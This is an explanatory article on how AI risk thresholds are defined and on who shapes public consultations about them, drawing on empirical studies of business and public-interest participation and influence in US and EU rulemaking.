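# Who actually shapes public consultations on AI risk thresholds

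## What is an AI risk threshold, and what does a public consultation on one decide?

In AI policy, a threshold is a predetermined point above which the company developing a model must do something more, such as add safeguards or stop. People often call any such point an "AI risk threshold", although only some of them limit risk itself. The idea comes from older industries. Aviation and nuclear regulators have published numerical limits on accidents for decades, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew on public consultation for the safety goals it issued in 1983.

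At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). California, New York and Illinois have since enacted oversight laws for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Several governments and international bodies have also asked the public where the limits should lie. How much the public can decide by responding depends on what a threshold contains.

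### Types of threshold

A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. The standard example comes from American aviation, where a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might require that releasing a model raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage through cyberattacks by no more than a given number of percentage points. That template comes from Koessler and colleagues, who could not find any developer with a clear limit of this kind.

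Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model can do and are usually paired with the safeguards that capability requires. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer Anthropic, includes one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic lists automated filters, access controls and security measures as the safeguards for this threshold.

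A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. It classifies general-purpose models above that figure as posing "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on their developers.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines red lines as model capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of mitigations, such as an AI system's ability to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

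These measures differ in how closely they track harm. Anyone with the training records can count operations, and can forecast them before training begins, but Koessler and colleagues call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Capabilities are a better proxy but harder to test. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues still recommend starting with risk by deciding how much is too much, then mapping how a capability could lead to harm, and setting the capability threshold at the level where the risk would pass that limit. In practice, most developers seem to start by setting the capability threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier AI frameworks use capabilities as a stand-in for risk and mainly capture whether a harm is possible, often neglecting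 the outside conditions that affect how likely it is.

Organizations use inconsistent terms for thresholds. OpenAI has called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". Anthropic heads a column of its policy "capability or usage threshold" but elsewhere in the policy discusses how to evaluate whether "risk thresholds" have been passed. The US standards agency NIST writes of "risk tolerances" where others write of thresholds. "Risk tolerance" is more useful as a term for the level of risk a person or group is willing to accept, given what they expect to gain and lose. A threshold is a rule that may apply to people with very different tolerances.

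"Red line" is an even more ambiguous term. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement by the end of 2026, uses it for prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system. A ban on a use restricts the people who operate a system but may leave its capabilities unchanged. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of mass surveillance, where one rule forbids people to deploy a system for it and a stricter rule requires developers to build systems that cannot do it. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed red lines in September 2026, a call that supporters of either rule could have welcomed. Supporters of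 either rule could also say yes to a consultation that asks whether they favour red lines.

### Four choices in every threshold

Setting any type of threshold means deciding which harm counts, what level of it to allow, who measures it, and what happens when a model exceeds that level.

The first choice, which harms a threshold covers, can settle a good deal before anyone argues about numbers. A draft US bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Changing either figure would do little for someone whose main worry is discrimination. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might cover only harms stemming directly from the development, deployment or use of AI, which in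 their example would exclude job losses caused by AI. A threshold can also limit the period in which harm counts. Counting only harm within 12 months fits the business calendar, but would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

The meaning of a threshold also depends on which risks it covers. US regulators of rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. This raised the total allowed only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, even though the new limit is more than three times each of the old ones.

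When people talk about thresholds, they usually have in mind the choice of a permitted level of risk, which need not be a single number. The UK regulator treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, under a principle common in British safety law, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer that declines to state a level still has one in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance because the framework ruled out "severe harm" without defining it, so each capability threshold worked as an unstated tolerance. That developer still accepts some risk each time it releases a model, but outsiders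 cannot see how much.

Whoever measures a model's risk can weaken a strict limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that a firm limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and that the estimates are uncertain enough to make this easy. The choice of baseline can also lower an estimate. Many developers measure marginal risk, the amount a model adds to the existing risk, but Ziosi and colleagues find that they use different baselines. Some compare a new model with their own previous one, others with competitors' models or with an earlier state of the world. If each release adds only a little risk to the one before, every model can pass while the total risk keeps rising.

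Finally, a threshold needs a consequence, which may be quite mild. A developer whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold can still release it, but must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Other rules might involve the board of directors or give a regulator a veto. Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take itself from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The requirements on a developer can therefore differ greatly between two thresholds that describe capabilities in identical words.

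### A worked example

A hypothetical rule might bar developers from releasing a model if an accredited outside assessor estimates that the release would create a yearly chance of more than 1 in 10,000 of an event killing 1,000 people. A developer over the limit would have to add safeguards and submit the model again.

At the limit, the expected toll is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 deaths a year, or an average of one per decade. The average is misleading because any given year would almost certainly have no deaths, while a rare year would have a catastrophe. The rule also applies to each release separately. If ten developers each have one model exactly at the limit, and the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one such event is about 1 in 1,000 a year and about 1 in 100 over a decade. Choosing the level therefore includes deciding whether to cap the risk per model or across the industry,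 which the headline number doesn't show.

Each part of the rule mixes questions that evidence could in principle answer with questions that it could not.

| Part of the rule | Questions of fact | Questions of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: an event killing 1,000 people | Could the model help cause one? How many would die? | Why deaths and not lost livelihoods? Is one disaster worse than 1,000 separate deaths? |
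| Level: 1 in 10,000 a year | How likely is the event with the model, and without it? | Is that chance worth taking for what the model offers, and to whom? |
| Measurement: an accredited outside assessor | How accurate have the assessor's methods been? | When estimates conflict, which error is worse: blocking a safe model or releasing a dangerous one? |
| Consequence: add safeguards and resubmit | How far would the safeguards lower the chance, and at what cost? | How much cost is too much, and who should bear it? |

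Suppose an assessor puts a model's chance of causing harm at 1 in 5,000, and the developer's own staff put it at 1 in 50,000. If the limit lies between those estimates, the model fails on the first and passes on the second, even if both sides agree on what risk is acceptable. Better evidence might settle their dispute. Now suppose everyone accepts the estimate of 1 in 5,000, but a patient hoping for new medicines would take that risk and a neighbour who expects no benefit would not. More testing will not resolve that disagreement. In either case, a respondent might tell the regulator that "the limit is too strict". Unless the respondent gives reasons, the regulator cannot tell whether they disagree about the size of the risk or about how much risk is acceptable.

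Existing limits show how far judgements can diverge. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of limits for accidents killing 1,000 people. A UK body responsible for the transport of dangerous substances deemed a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable, which puts the invented rule exactly at that limit. The Swiss environment office, dealing with fixed installations and tunnels, set its limit at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The difference in activities may explain part of the gap, but the size of the disaster cannot, because it is the same in both cases.

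The OECD's account of an expert meeting at the 2025 AI Action Summit, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes thresholds as answers to the question "how safe is safe enough?". Participants acknowledged that such answers are full of value judgements, which a precise probability tends to hide.

### Three kinds of consultation

Officials or legislators formally make all four choices, not the public through a consultation. Consultations differ in how much those officials or legislators have already decided when they ask, and in what they owe the people who reply.

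The strongest duty is in US notice-and-comment rulemaking, the usual route to a binding federal regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, considers them and issues a final rule with its reasons. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. A well-argued objection to the 1 in 10,000 figure would therefore oblige the agency to explain its decision, but not to change the figure. Comments don't count as votes, so a thousand copies of one letter have the same legal effect as one copy. The agency has also made all four choices in draft by the time it invites comments. Courts expect the final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so if comments persuade the agency to count an entirely different harm, it may have to start again with a new notice.

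In a request for information, the government asks for views without tying them to a proposed rule, and it has no duty to answer them. Respondents can therefore question anything, including whether a threshold is the right tool. But the agency can also ignore every reply, and nobody can take it to court for doing so.

European and intergovernmental consultations vary more. The EU treaties require the European Commission to consult widely before it proposes legislation, and the Commission commonly does so by posting an online questionnaire and publishing a summary of the replies. Respondents have no general right to a reasoned answer comparable to the one in the United States. Consultations by bodies such as the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, are further from binding law. In its 2024 consultation on AI thresholds, the OECD posted six open questions online. The responses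 fed into a research paper, which governments may use or ignore.

### Participation, access, influence and preference attainment

People asking who shapes a threshold often conflate four things that need different evidence. Participation means submitting a comment or attending a meeting, and a list of names can establish it. Access means speaking with the drafters directly. Its timing matters because a conversation before the draft exists can influence all four choices, while one held a week before publication may change only a minor detail. Meeting records show who had access where officials keep and publish them.

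Preference attainment is how closely the final text matches what a participant asked for. Influence is a change in the outcome that would not have happened without that participant. Researchers can measure preference attainment by comparing documents, but it is easily mistaken for influence.

Comparing a final rule with what a commenter asked for doesn't show how much influence the commenter had. Suppose an agency proposes a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000, a developer asks for 1 in 1,000, and the final rule has 1 in 1,000. The developer's comment may have caused the change, but if the agency's own economists had already recommended the looser figure, the developer had no influence. Now suppose a safety group asks for 1 in a million and the final rule has 1 in 10,000. If the agency would otherwise have loosened the threshold to 1 in 1,000, the group made the rule ten times stricter.

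A developer can also influence a rule without taking part in the consultation, for example if the regulator copies its capability thresholds from the developer's published framework. Counting submissions would miss this influence. To show influence, a researcher needs some evidence of what officials would have done otherwise, such as an earlier draft or an internal memo, and a reason to rule out others who were asking for the same thing as the cause.

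## Who takes part in regulatory consultations, and at what stage?

Participation and access are better documented than influence, and researchers were counting both long before governments began consulting on AI. In one American case with unusually full records, companies sent about four-fifths of the comments on draft rules, and their lead was far larger in the years before the rules were drafted. The findings are more mixed for transport agencies and the European Commission, partly because researchers counted different things there.

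### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examines 90 rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009, nearly all of its rules on toxic air pollution from large industrial sites. Each rule covers one industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. The EPA has to find the plants with the lowest emissions in that industry and turn what they achieve into a numerical limit for the rest. Much of the data it needs belongs to the companies it is about to regulate.

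The EPA has a reputation for resisting gifts, promises of jobs and other crude forms of industry capture. Wagner and colleagues reasoned that if its rulemaking still favoured industry, the cause was more likely to be the procedure than the staff.

Law students went through the EPA's log of letters, calls, meetings and comments for each rule and recorded who made each contact, its type and its date. The log is incomplete for the years before a proposal, because the law did not require the EPA to record contacts then. Former EPA employees suggested that who made an early contact did not affect whether the agency logged it, so the ratio between the two sides is probably more reliable than the totals.

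| Stage | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal (about four years) | 84 informal contacts per rule, plus 86 exchanges about formal information requests | 0.7 contacts per rule |
| Comment period (usually 60 to 90 days) | 81% of comments; commented on every rule | 4% of comments; commented on 48% of rules |
| After the final rule | Petitions or lawsuits on 9 rules | Petitions or lawsuits on 4 rules |

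Before the proposal, industry had about 120 informal contacts with the EPA for every one that a public interest group had. State regulators fell in between, with nine per rule. The EPA itself initiated more than a third of the informal letters and other written messages, in addition to its formal requests for information. All four choices in a threshold are still open at this stage.

Wagner and colleagues had no comparable log of informal contacts after the final rule, so they counted petitions, lawsuits and revisions instead. They found petitions or lawsuits against 20 rules. Seven more filings, not shown in the table, were joint, and the two sides were closer to even at this stage than at any earlier one. The EPA later revised 70% of the 90 rules, on average about five times each, and most of these revisions had no new comment period. At least half of the revised rules had no recorded petition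 or lawsuit, so it is unclear who asked for the changes, if anyone did.

Settlement talks can also reduce the number of participants. Wagner and colleagues cite Cary Coglianese's research on EPA hazardous-waste rules. One of these rules, on wood preserving, drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, but only three groups took part in the lawsuit that followed. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had been very active during the rulemaking but stayed out of the litigation, which undercut positions they had already won.

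The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines. Wagner and colleagues believed that public interest groups had brought most or all of the suits behind those orders, but had not yet confirmed this. A deadline suit is simple, since the group only has to show that Congress set a date and the agency missed it. The groups therefore seem to have strongly influenced when the rules appeared but taken little part in deciding their content. The suits may even have worked against the groups, because an agency in a hurry depends more on the companies that already have the data.

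The 4% figure also somewhat understates support for stricter limits. States sent about twice as many comments as public interest groups. In a sample of 35 rules, the states that took a clear position mostly wanted more protection, although states often disagreed with one another about the same rule.

Other American studies found smaller gaps between business and public interest groups in the number of comments. Wagner and colleagues cite a study of 40 lower-profile rules at four agencies, in which business sent 57% of comments and public interest groups 6%. Another study, by Coglianese, covered 25 significant EPA rules. Businesses took part in 96% of them and national environmental groups in 44%. Industry's 81% share is therefore on the high side, but public interest groups commonly miss about half the rules.

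### Off-the-record contacts at transport agencies

The pattern seen at the EPA before a proposal does not hold everywhere. Susan Webb Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2011) studied 19 rules at seven US transport-related agencies. Each rule began with an advance notice, in which an agency asks the public questions before it writes a proposal. Yackee's team telephoned a sample of the people who had replied and asked whether they had also communicated with officials outside their written comments.

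Of the 126 who answered that question, 49 said yes, and most of those had met officials face to face. Only 31% of the 49 represented business, while 39% represented government bodies, mainly state transport departments. The rest included public interest groups, academics, unions and private citizens.

This conflicts less with the EPA findings than it seems to. Yackee counted participants, so a trade association that rang officials forty times would count once, whereas Wagner and colleagues would have counted forty contacts. The survey also reached only people who had sent a written comment. Yackee argues that this covers most lobbyists, because anyone who might later sue has a reason to get their views on the record. But the survey would miss a company that relied entirely on private meetings.

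The advance notices may explain part of the difference, because they publicly announced that a rule was coming at a stage when the EPA was mostly talking to industry. Agencies use them for a minority of rules. From 1995 to 2006, the US government's regulatory agenda listed 647 rules that began with an advance notice, while agencies issued 6,146 final rules through notice and comment. Yackee also warns that agencies may choose this procedure when they already want outside groups involved.

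Yackee estimated that people with off-the-record contacts had an 82% chance of seeing the rule move in the direction they wanted, compared with 58% for people without them. The link held after accounting for other lobbying tactics and, separately, for how prominent and complex the rule was. This is stronger evidence that these people got what they wanted than that they influenced the rule, since officials may spend more time with people they already agree with. But people with private contacts were also more likely to give officials data, studies or draft wording, which is one way they could have influenced the rule.

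Six of the 19 rules never reached a formal proposal, so anyone who waited for the ordinary comment period would have had no chance to comment on them.

### Who answers the European Commission

The European Commission consults before it proposes legislation, so anyone can take part in some of the work that happens in private in the United States. Business has still supplied most of the replies. The main study, *Determinants of Upper-Class Dominance in the Heavenly Chorus* (Rasmussen and Carroll, 2013), is summarised in *Countering Bias?* (Binderkrantz, Blom-Hansen and Senninger, 2019). It analysed 220 online consultations from 2001 to 2010 and found that business interests dominated them even more than they dominated the EU's register of interest groups.

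That is a demanding comparison, because business groups already outnumber others among EU lobbyists. But Binderkrantz and colleagues point out that nobody knows how far the register itself departs from a fair balance of interests, so the comparison cannot show what an unbiased consultation would look like.

*Open Stakeholder Consultations at the European Level* examined the 2011 consultations and also found that industry and business organisations dominated most of them, with little participation by citizens and non-profit groups. *Who feeds information to regulators?* looked at the EU's regulatory agencies, which are separate from the Commission, and found that most of the information they received through consultations came from the interests they regulate.

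The Commission also consults in ways other than online questionnaires. Binderkrantz and colleagues coded 368 major policy initiatives from 2011 to 2016 and recorded which kinds of participant took part in each consultation format. The table shows the percentage of cases with at least one participant of each kind.

| Participant | Open online consultation | Stakeholder conference | Meeting with the responsible department |
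|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 90% | 75% | 61% |
| National, regional or local authorities | 92% | 82% | 66% |
| Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | 66% | 51% | 34% |
| Individual citizens | 66% | 5% | 0% |
| Trade unions | 20% | 16% | 14% |

These figures look much more balanced than Rasmussen and Carroll's, but the two are compatible because a consultation with one reply from an NGO and two hundred from companies would count once in each row. The table is more useful for comparing formats. NGOs appeared about three-quarters as often as business in open online consultations, but only a little over half as often in meetings with the department writing the proposal, where citizens did not appear at all.

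The figures come from the Commission's own reports, and officials have an incentive to make their consultations look thorough. The figures also leave out who sat on the expert groups and other closed committees that the Commission used in about 60% of cases. Separate research that Binderkrantz and colleagues cite found that business also dominated expert groups, though less clearly than it dominated online consultations. A closed format can therefore be less lopsided than an open one if officials choose the members with some care.

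### Why companies take part more

The usual explanation starts with how a rule distributes its costs and benefits. Suppose a rule costs 50 companies $100 million a year and brings 300 million people benefits worth $300 million. Each company would lose $2 million, enough to pay a lawyer and an engineer to fight the rule. The rule is worth having, but each member of the public would gain only a dollar, so hardly anyone has a reason to spend an afternoon defending it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson predicted in 1980 that regulators would be at risk of capture in such cases unless someone stepped in to represent the public.

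In the US, Wagner and colleagues found that rules costing more than $100 million a year drew significantly more comments from industry and states than cheaper rules did, but no more from public interest groups. In the EU, according to Binderkrantz and colleagues, business took part in 97% of consultations on rules for a specific business sector and 76% of those on general regulation. NGOs took part less often in the sector-specific consultations (61%) than in the general ones (74%).

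The need for expertise is a second barrier to participation. An EPA official told Coglianese that the agency worked closely with companies because it would otherwise write ridiculous rules, since "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". A corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really begun its own work. Few public interest groups could afford to do that once, let alone for 90 industries. Similarly, Maiken Røed and co-author Hansen studied 350 Commission consultations from 2001 to 2012 and found that participation was more biased when the proposal was complex.

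People also have to find out about a consultation in time. A company that receives an information request from the EPA learns that a rule is coming years before the proposal, while public interest groups receive no such request. In the Wagner study, 19% of public interest comments arrived late, compared with 9.5% of industry's. The Commission runs more than 100 public consultations a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Is the EU’s consultation process broken?*, so following them all takes a lot of work. Røed and Hansen argue that online consultations help citizen groups that cannot afford a presence in Brussels. These groups save on travel and an office, but they still need someone who understands the proposal.

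Most of these conditions also apply to AI thresholds. A few developers would bear the direct costs, and they hold the training records and many of the test results that a regulator would want. The main difference is that AI gets far more public attention than boat manufacturing emissions.

### When the public does respond

Public attention seems to matter a good deal to who takes part. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 air pollution rules, with 32 articles in nineteen years. Those 12 rules drew an average of 9.7 comments from public interest groups, compared with 1.35 for the others, although the number varied widely from rule to rule. The coverage may not have brought in the groups, because about 60% of it appeared after the comment period had closed. Wagner and colleagues suggest that active groups may help make a rule newsworthy. In the EU, Røed and Hansen found that participation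 was less biased when a proposal had a higher public profile.

The European Commission received 6,400 replies to its online consultation on REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, whereas the EPA's air pollution rules drew an average of about 40 comments each. When a consultation draws thousands of replies, each side's share of them can be a poor guide to who is supplying the regulator with information.

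A rule with 43 comments, 35 of them from industry, is close to the EPA average. Industry's share is 81%, but it would fall below 1% if 5,000 residents wrote in asking for cleaner air. The agency would learn something about how many people care, and perhaps about how much risk they will accept. But to decide whether a filter works at high temperatures, it would still have the same 35 industry comments and the same few from anyone able to check them.

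Counting comments can exaggerate industry's contribution too. Thirty-five companies might all repeat their trade association's points, which would add 35 comments but no new arguments. A fairer measure would count the separate issues each side raised and the evidence it gave for them, but this takes much longer than counting comments and requires more judgement.

US courts also expect comments to be specific. In 2004, a federal appeals court refused to hear several objections by public interest groups to an EPA rule on toxic air pollution because the groups had not raised them in written comments. The groups pointed to comments from states, but the court ruled that these were too vague to have alerted the EPA to the problem.

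## Whose comments change the final rule?

A company that sends most of the comments on a rule will not necessarily get most of the changes. Researchers have compared hundreds of proposed rules with the final versions and checked whose requests the changes match. Most of those who studied American agencies found that business does better than other commenters, and the larger recent datasets suggest that money and expertise account for much of its lead. In European studies, business does less well. Nearly all of this research measures preference attainment, meaning whether commenters got what they wanted, so it provides weaker evidence about why they got it.

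### How to measure a commenter's success

Hand-coding is the oldest method. Researchers read what each commenter asked for, compare the proposed rule with the final one, and score how far the rule moved in the direction the commenter wanted. In *Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord uses a scale from 2 (the agency did most of what the commenter asked) to −2 (the rule moved decidedly in the opposite direction).

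One of the rules in that study was a 2008 EPA proposal to stop letting companies measure large particles of air pollution as a stand-in for finer ones. An industry-led coalition of 129 commenters wanted to keep the stand-in, while three environmental groups led by Earthjustice wanted it abolished immediately. Six state regulators asked only for more time. The EPA abolished the stand-in but let states delay enforcement. Judge-Lord scored the industry coalition at −1, the environmental groups at 1 and the six states at 2. The states scored highest because they had asked for so little. Someone who requests a small change, or one the agency already had in mind, looks more successful on this scale than someone who demands a great deal and gets half of it.

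Text comparison is much faster, and researchers can run it on tens of thousands of comments. Software searches for strings of words that appear in a comment and in the final rule but not in the proposal, assuming that agencies borrow wording from the comments they accept. But agencies also repeat a commenter's words to reject them, and if a company persuades an agency to delete a clause, there may be no new words to find.

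A newer method uses footnotes to tie comment letters to specific decisions. Some agencies name the commenters on each side when they explain why they changed a rule, so a researcher can record whom the agency cited for each change and whether the change went the way those commenters wanted. But officials choose whom to cite, and they have a legal reason to cite well-argued letters whether or not the letters changed anyone's mind.

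Libgober and Carpenter (2018), in *Lobbying with Lawyers*, instead used share price movements within a single day to test whether banks that commented on Federal Reserve rules had influenced the rules. Investors have money at stake, so their reaction is some evidence of who gained. This evidence is available only for companies with traded shares, which excludes public interest groups.

### Business against everyone else

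In 1998, Marissa Martino Golden published one of the first systematic studies, which examined eleven rules at three agencies responsible for the environment, road safety and housing. Businesses sent most of the comments on the environmental and road safety rules, but Golden found little sign that they had undue influence. When commenters disagreed, agencies tended to side with those who supported the proposal. These supporters may have got what they wanted without influencing the rule, because the agency already agreed with them.

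Eight years later, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee reached a different conclusion in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They used a larger sample of more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from business predicted how the final rule would differ from the proposal. Business got more of what it wanted on rules where it supplied a larger share of the comments.

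That last result has at least two explanations. An agency that gets the same request from nine out of ten commenters may take it for a consensus and grant it. Or the rules that draw comments almost entirely from business may be ones that few others care much about, so the agency has little to lose by granting the request. Recruiting more public interest groups to balance a consultation would help if the first explanation is right, but might achieve nothing if the second is.

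Eleven rules are too few to detect a moderate advantage, so I would put more weight on the larger sample.

In their work on air pollution, Wagner and colleagues also found that changes made after the comment period favoured industry by four to one. Business influence has limits, though. Yackee (2006) found in a related analysis of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention to a rule, but that attention from the president made no such difference.

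### Wealth and expertise

"Business" is a crude category, because firms in the same industry can have different interests and different access to regulators. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to limit the fees that banks charge on debit card payments, but exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Small banks still worried that a cap on their large competitors would set the price for everyone. Their trade association asked for a rule requiring card networks to keep separate rates for large and small banks, and the Federal Reserve declined. Its officials had held several individual meetings with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, but none with any small bank.

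In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024), Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues studied whether richer organisations do better than poorer ones of a similar kind. They collected all 264,709 comments on the rules that seven agencies wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis. They matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organisations whose finances they could look up, and compared those organisations with about 27,000 similar ones that had never commented.

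Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment, and those that did so commented on more rules. They also had more success. Carpenter and colleagues measured success by counting the words in phrases of at least ten words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Organisations with more members had no such advantage.

Wealth seems to buy expertise. *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that companies worth more than $10 billion used about 1,000 technical terms per comment, while smaller companies averaged 100. For each legal citation in a comment, about 14 more of its words appeared in the final rule. In the statistical analysis, such sophistication accounted for a large share of the link between wealth and success in changing rules, while campaign donations and lobbying budgets accounted for little.

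Length may explain part of the pattern, since a 60-page comment has room for more legal citations than a two-page one and more phrases that could match the rule. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the agency and the commenter may both have copied a passage from somewhere else. But they also read the highest-scoring comments and found that agencies had often made the requested changes. For instance, the credit rating company Standard & Poor's asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to drop a requirement to track whether certain debts were paid off, and the SEC dropped it and cited the comment.

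Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group, was one of the five top scorers. It proposed that a restriction on banks' investments also cover the investments of their top employees, and it got that change. Expert comments can evidently succeed without a large budget, although few groups can write one for free.

Other research on financial rules is less consistent. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study by Ban and You, who found that the SEC was more likely to name organisations that spent more on lobbying. Rashin, who examined thousands of comments on SEC rules, found no link between an organisation's resources and its ability to secure changes. Both findings could be right, because an agency can discuss a bank's argument at length and then reject it.

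### Company letters to the SEC

Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, traced footnotes to try to separate the attention comments received from their success. They studied 25 SEC rules from 2007 to 2023 on corporate governance matters such as executive pay and shareholder votes. They used GPT-4 to classify each of the 6,621 distinct letters on these rules as favouring management, favouring shareholders or neutral. They also used it, with manual checks, to identify 49 substantial changes between the proposed and final rules.

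The SEC proposed making executives who trade their own company's shares under a plan fixed in advance wait 120 days before trading under a new plan. Chevron, FedEx and others argued that this was too long, while the trade union federation AFL-CIO and several investor groups supported a long wait. The final rule cut the minimum to 90 days. Du and colleagues therefore counted one favourable change for each company letter that the SEC had cited on this point, and one unfavourable change for each cited letter on the other side. A letter's score is its favourable changes minus its unfavourable ones.

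The SEC cited 61% of letters from listed companies and 7% of letters from individuals. Companies scored an average of 0.24 and law firms 0.34, while academics and trade unions both scored about −0.1. After accounting for the rule and the letter's length and quality, a company letter scored 0.35 higher than one from an academic, or roughly one extra favourable change for every three letters. Citations alone are a poor measure of influence. Although the SEC cited institutional investors, such as pension funds, more often than it cited academics, the investors were no more successful at getting changes they wanted.

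These scores depend heavily on the direction of the SEC's changes. Of the 41 changes with a clear direction, 28 favoured management, so a pro-management letter was likely to score well if the SEC cited it. That would be true even if the SEC had planned all along to relax its proposed rules. Du and colleagues reply that investors would have expected a planned relaxation, but share prices moved when the SEC published the final rules. Companies whose pro-management letters matched a change lost 0.7% over three days relative to the market, while other companies that had sent letters gained 0.7%.

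The price movements are good evidence that the final rules surprised investors, but weaker evidence that the letters caused the changes, because private meetings could have produced the same surprise. Du and colleagues accept this and treat the letters as the visible part of a wider lobbying strategy. The falling prices also suggest that the letters served executives at the expense of shareholders. More than 96% of company letters favoured management, and companies with signs of weak oversight, such as a chief executive who also chairs the board, were more likely to write.

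Du and colleagues differ from Carpenter's team on why some commenters do better. They had GPT-4 rate the quality of each letter. Higher-quality letters did better, but quality made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for who wrote them. Quality and authorship are hard to separate, because law firms' letters scored highest (8.2 out of 10) and individuals' letters lowest (3.4). But an agency also has reason to consider who might sue it. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' right to nominate directors after the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sued.

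### Coalitions of unlike groups

Organisations with less money can try to make up for it by working together. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), the political scientist Maraam Dwidar describes her study of comments that several groups had signed jointly, covering about 350 rules from some 90 agencies between 2005 and 2015. She used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much text each comment shared with the final rule. To check that commenters quoting the proposal had not distorted the results, she removed those quotations by hand from one year's comments, about 225 in all, and the new scores closely matched the old ones.

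Coalitions did considerably better when they combined different types of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group. Combining Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups did not help, nor did having business members or more money. Dwidar suggests that a mixed coalition has already settled its own disagreements, which improves the proposal and makes it more credible to officials with thousands of comments to read.

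Different kinds of groups may also join forces mainly on requests that almost anyone would accept, which would probably have succeeded without a coalition. Dwidar built her sample from active interest groups rather than from rules, so her results describe lobbying by experienced organisations. She also found that coalitions did better on rules that attracted less attention and had fewer opponents.

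### Mass comment campaigns

Judge-Lord counted more than 58 million comments to 161 federal agencies on about 45,000 rulemakings between 2005 and 2020. The total is this high partly because advocacy groups often ask their supporters to send an agency the same letter.

Most researchers have assumed that form letters achieve little. Steven Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules and found that the agency was more likely to refer to organisations' detailed comments than to form letters, and that its changes matched the detailed comments better. Judge-Lord, who summarises this work, thinks it makes the wrong comparison. When the Sierra Club's lawyers write a long technical comment and its digital team collects signatures on a short one, the form letters are meant to support the lawyers' comment. It would be more useful to compare technical comments that have a campaign behind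 them with those that don't.

Judge-Lord sampled 31 rules with a mass campaign and 45 without, and grouped the commenters into 256 coalitions, 102 of them single organisations. Judge-Lord counted a coalition as having run a campaign if it generated at least 100 form letters. Campaigns made little clear difference. Fifteen environmental groups gathered about 944,000 comments supporting a 2015 rule on which waters the Clean Water Act protects, and scored 1. Earthjustice's coalition of three also scored 1 on the fine-particle rule, without a campaign.

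Organisations commenting on rules with a mass campaign scored −0.75 on average, compared with about zero across the whole sample. The campaigns may not have caused the lower scores, because groups tend to run them on the most contested rules, sometimes when they already expect to lose and sometimes mainly to recruit members. Public interest coalitions ran 35 of the 46 campaigns in the sample, so the comparison also partly reflects which side ran them.

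Campaigns may work better on politicians than on officials. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved when advocacy groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions with more legislators on their side did better. But legislators sided disproportionately with business coalitions, so the groups that run most campaigns may lose much of this benefit.

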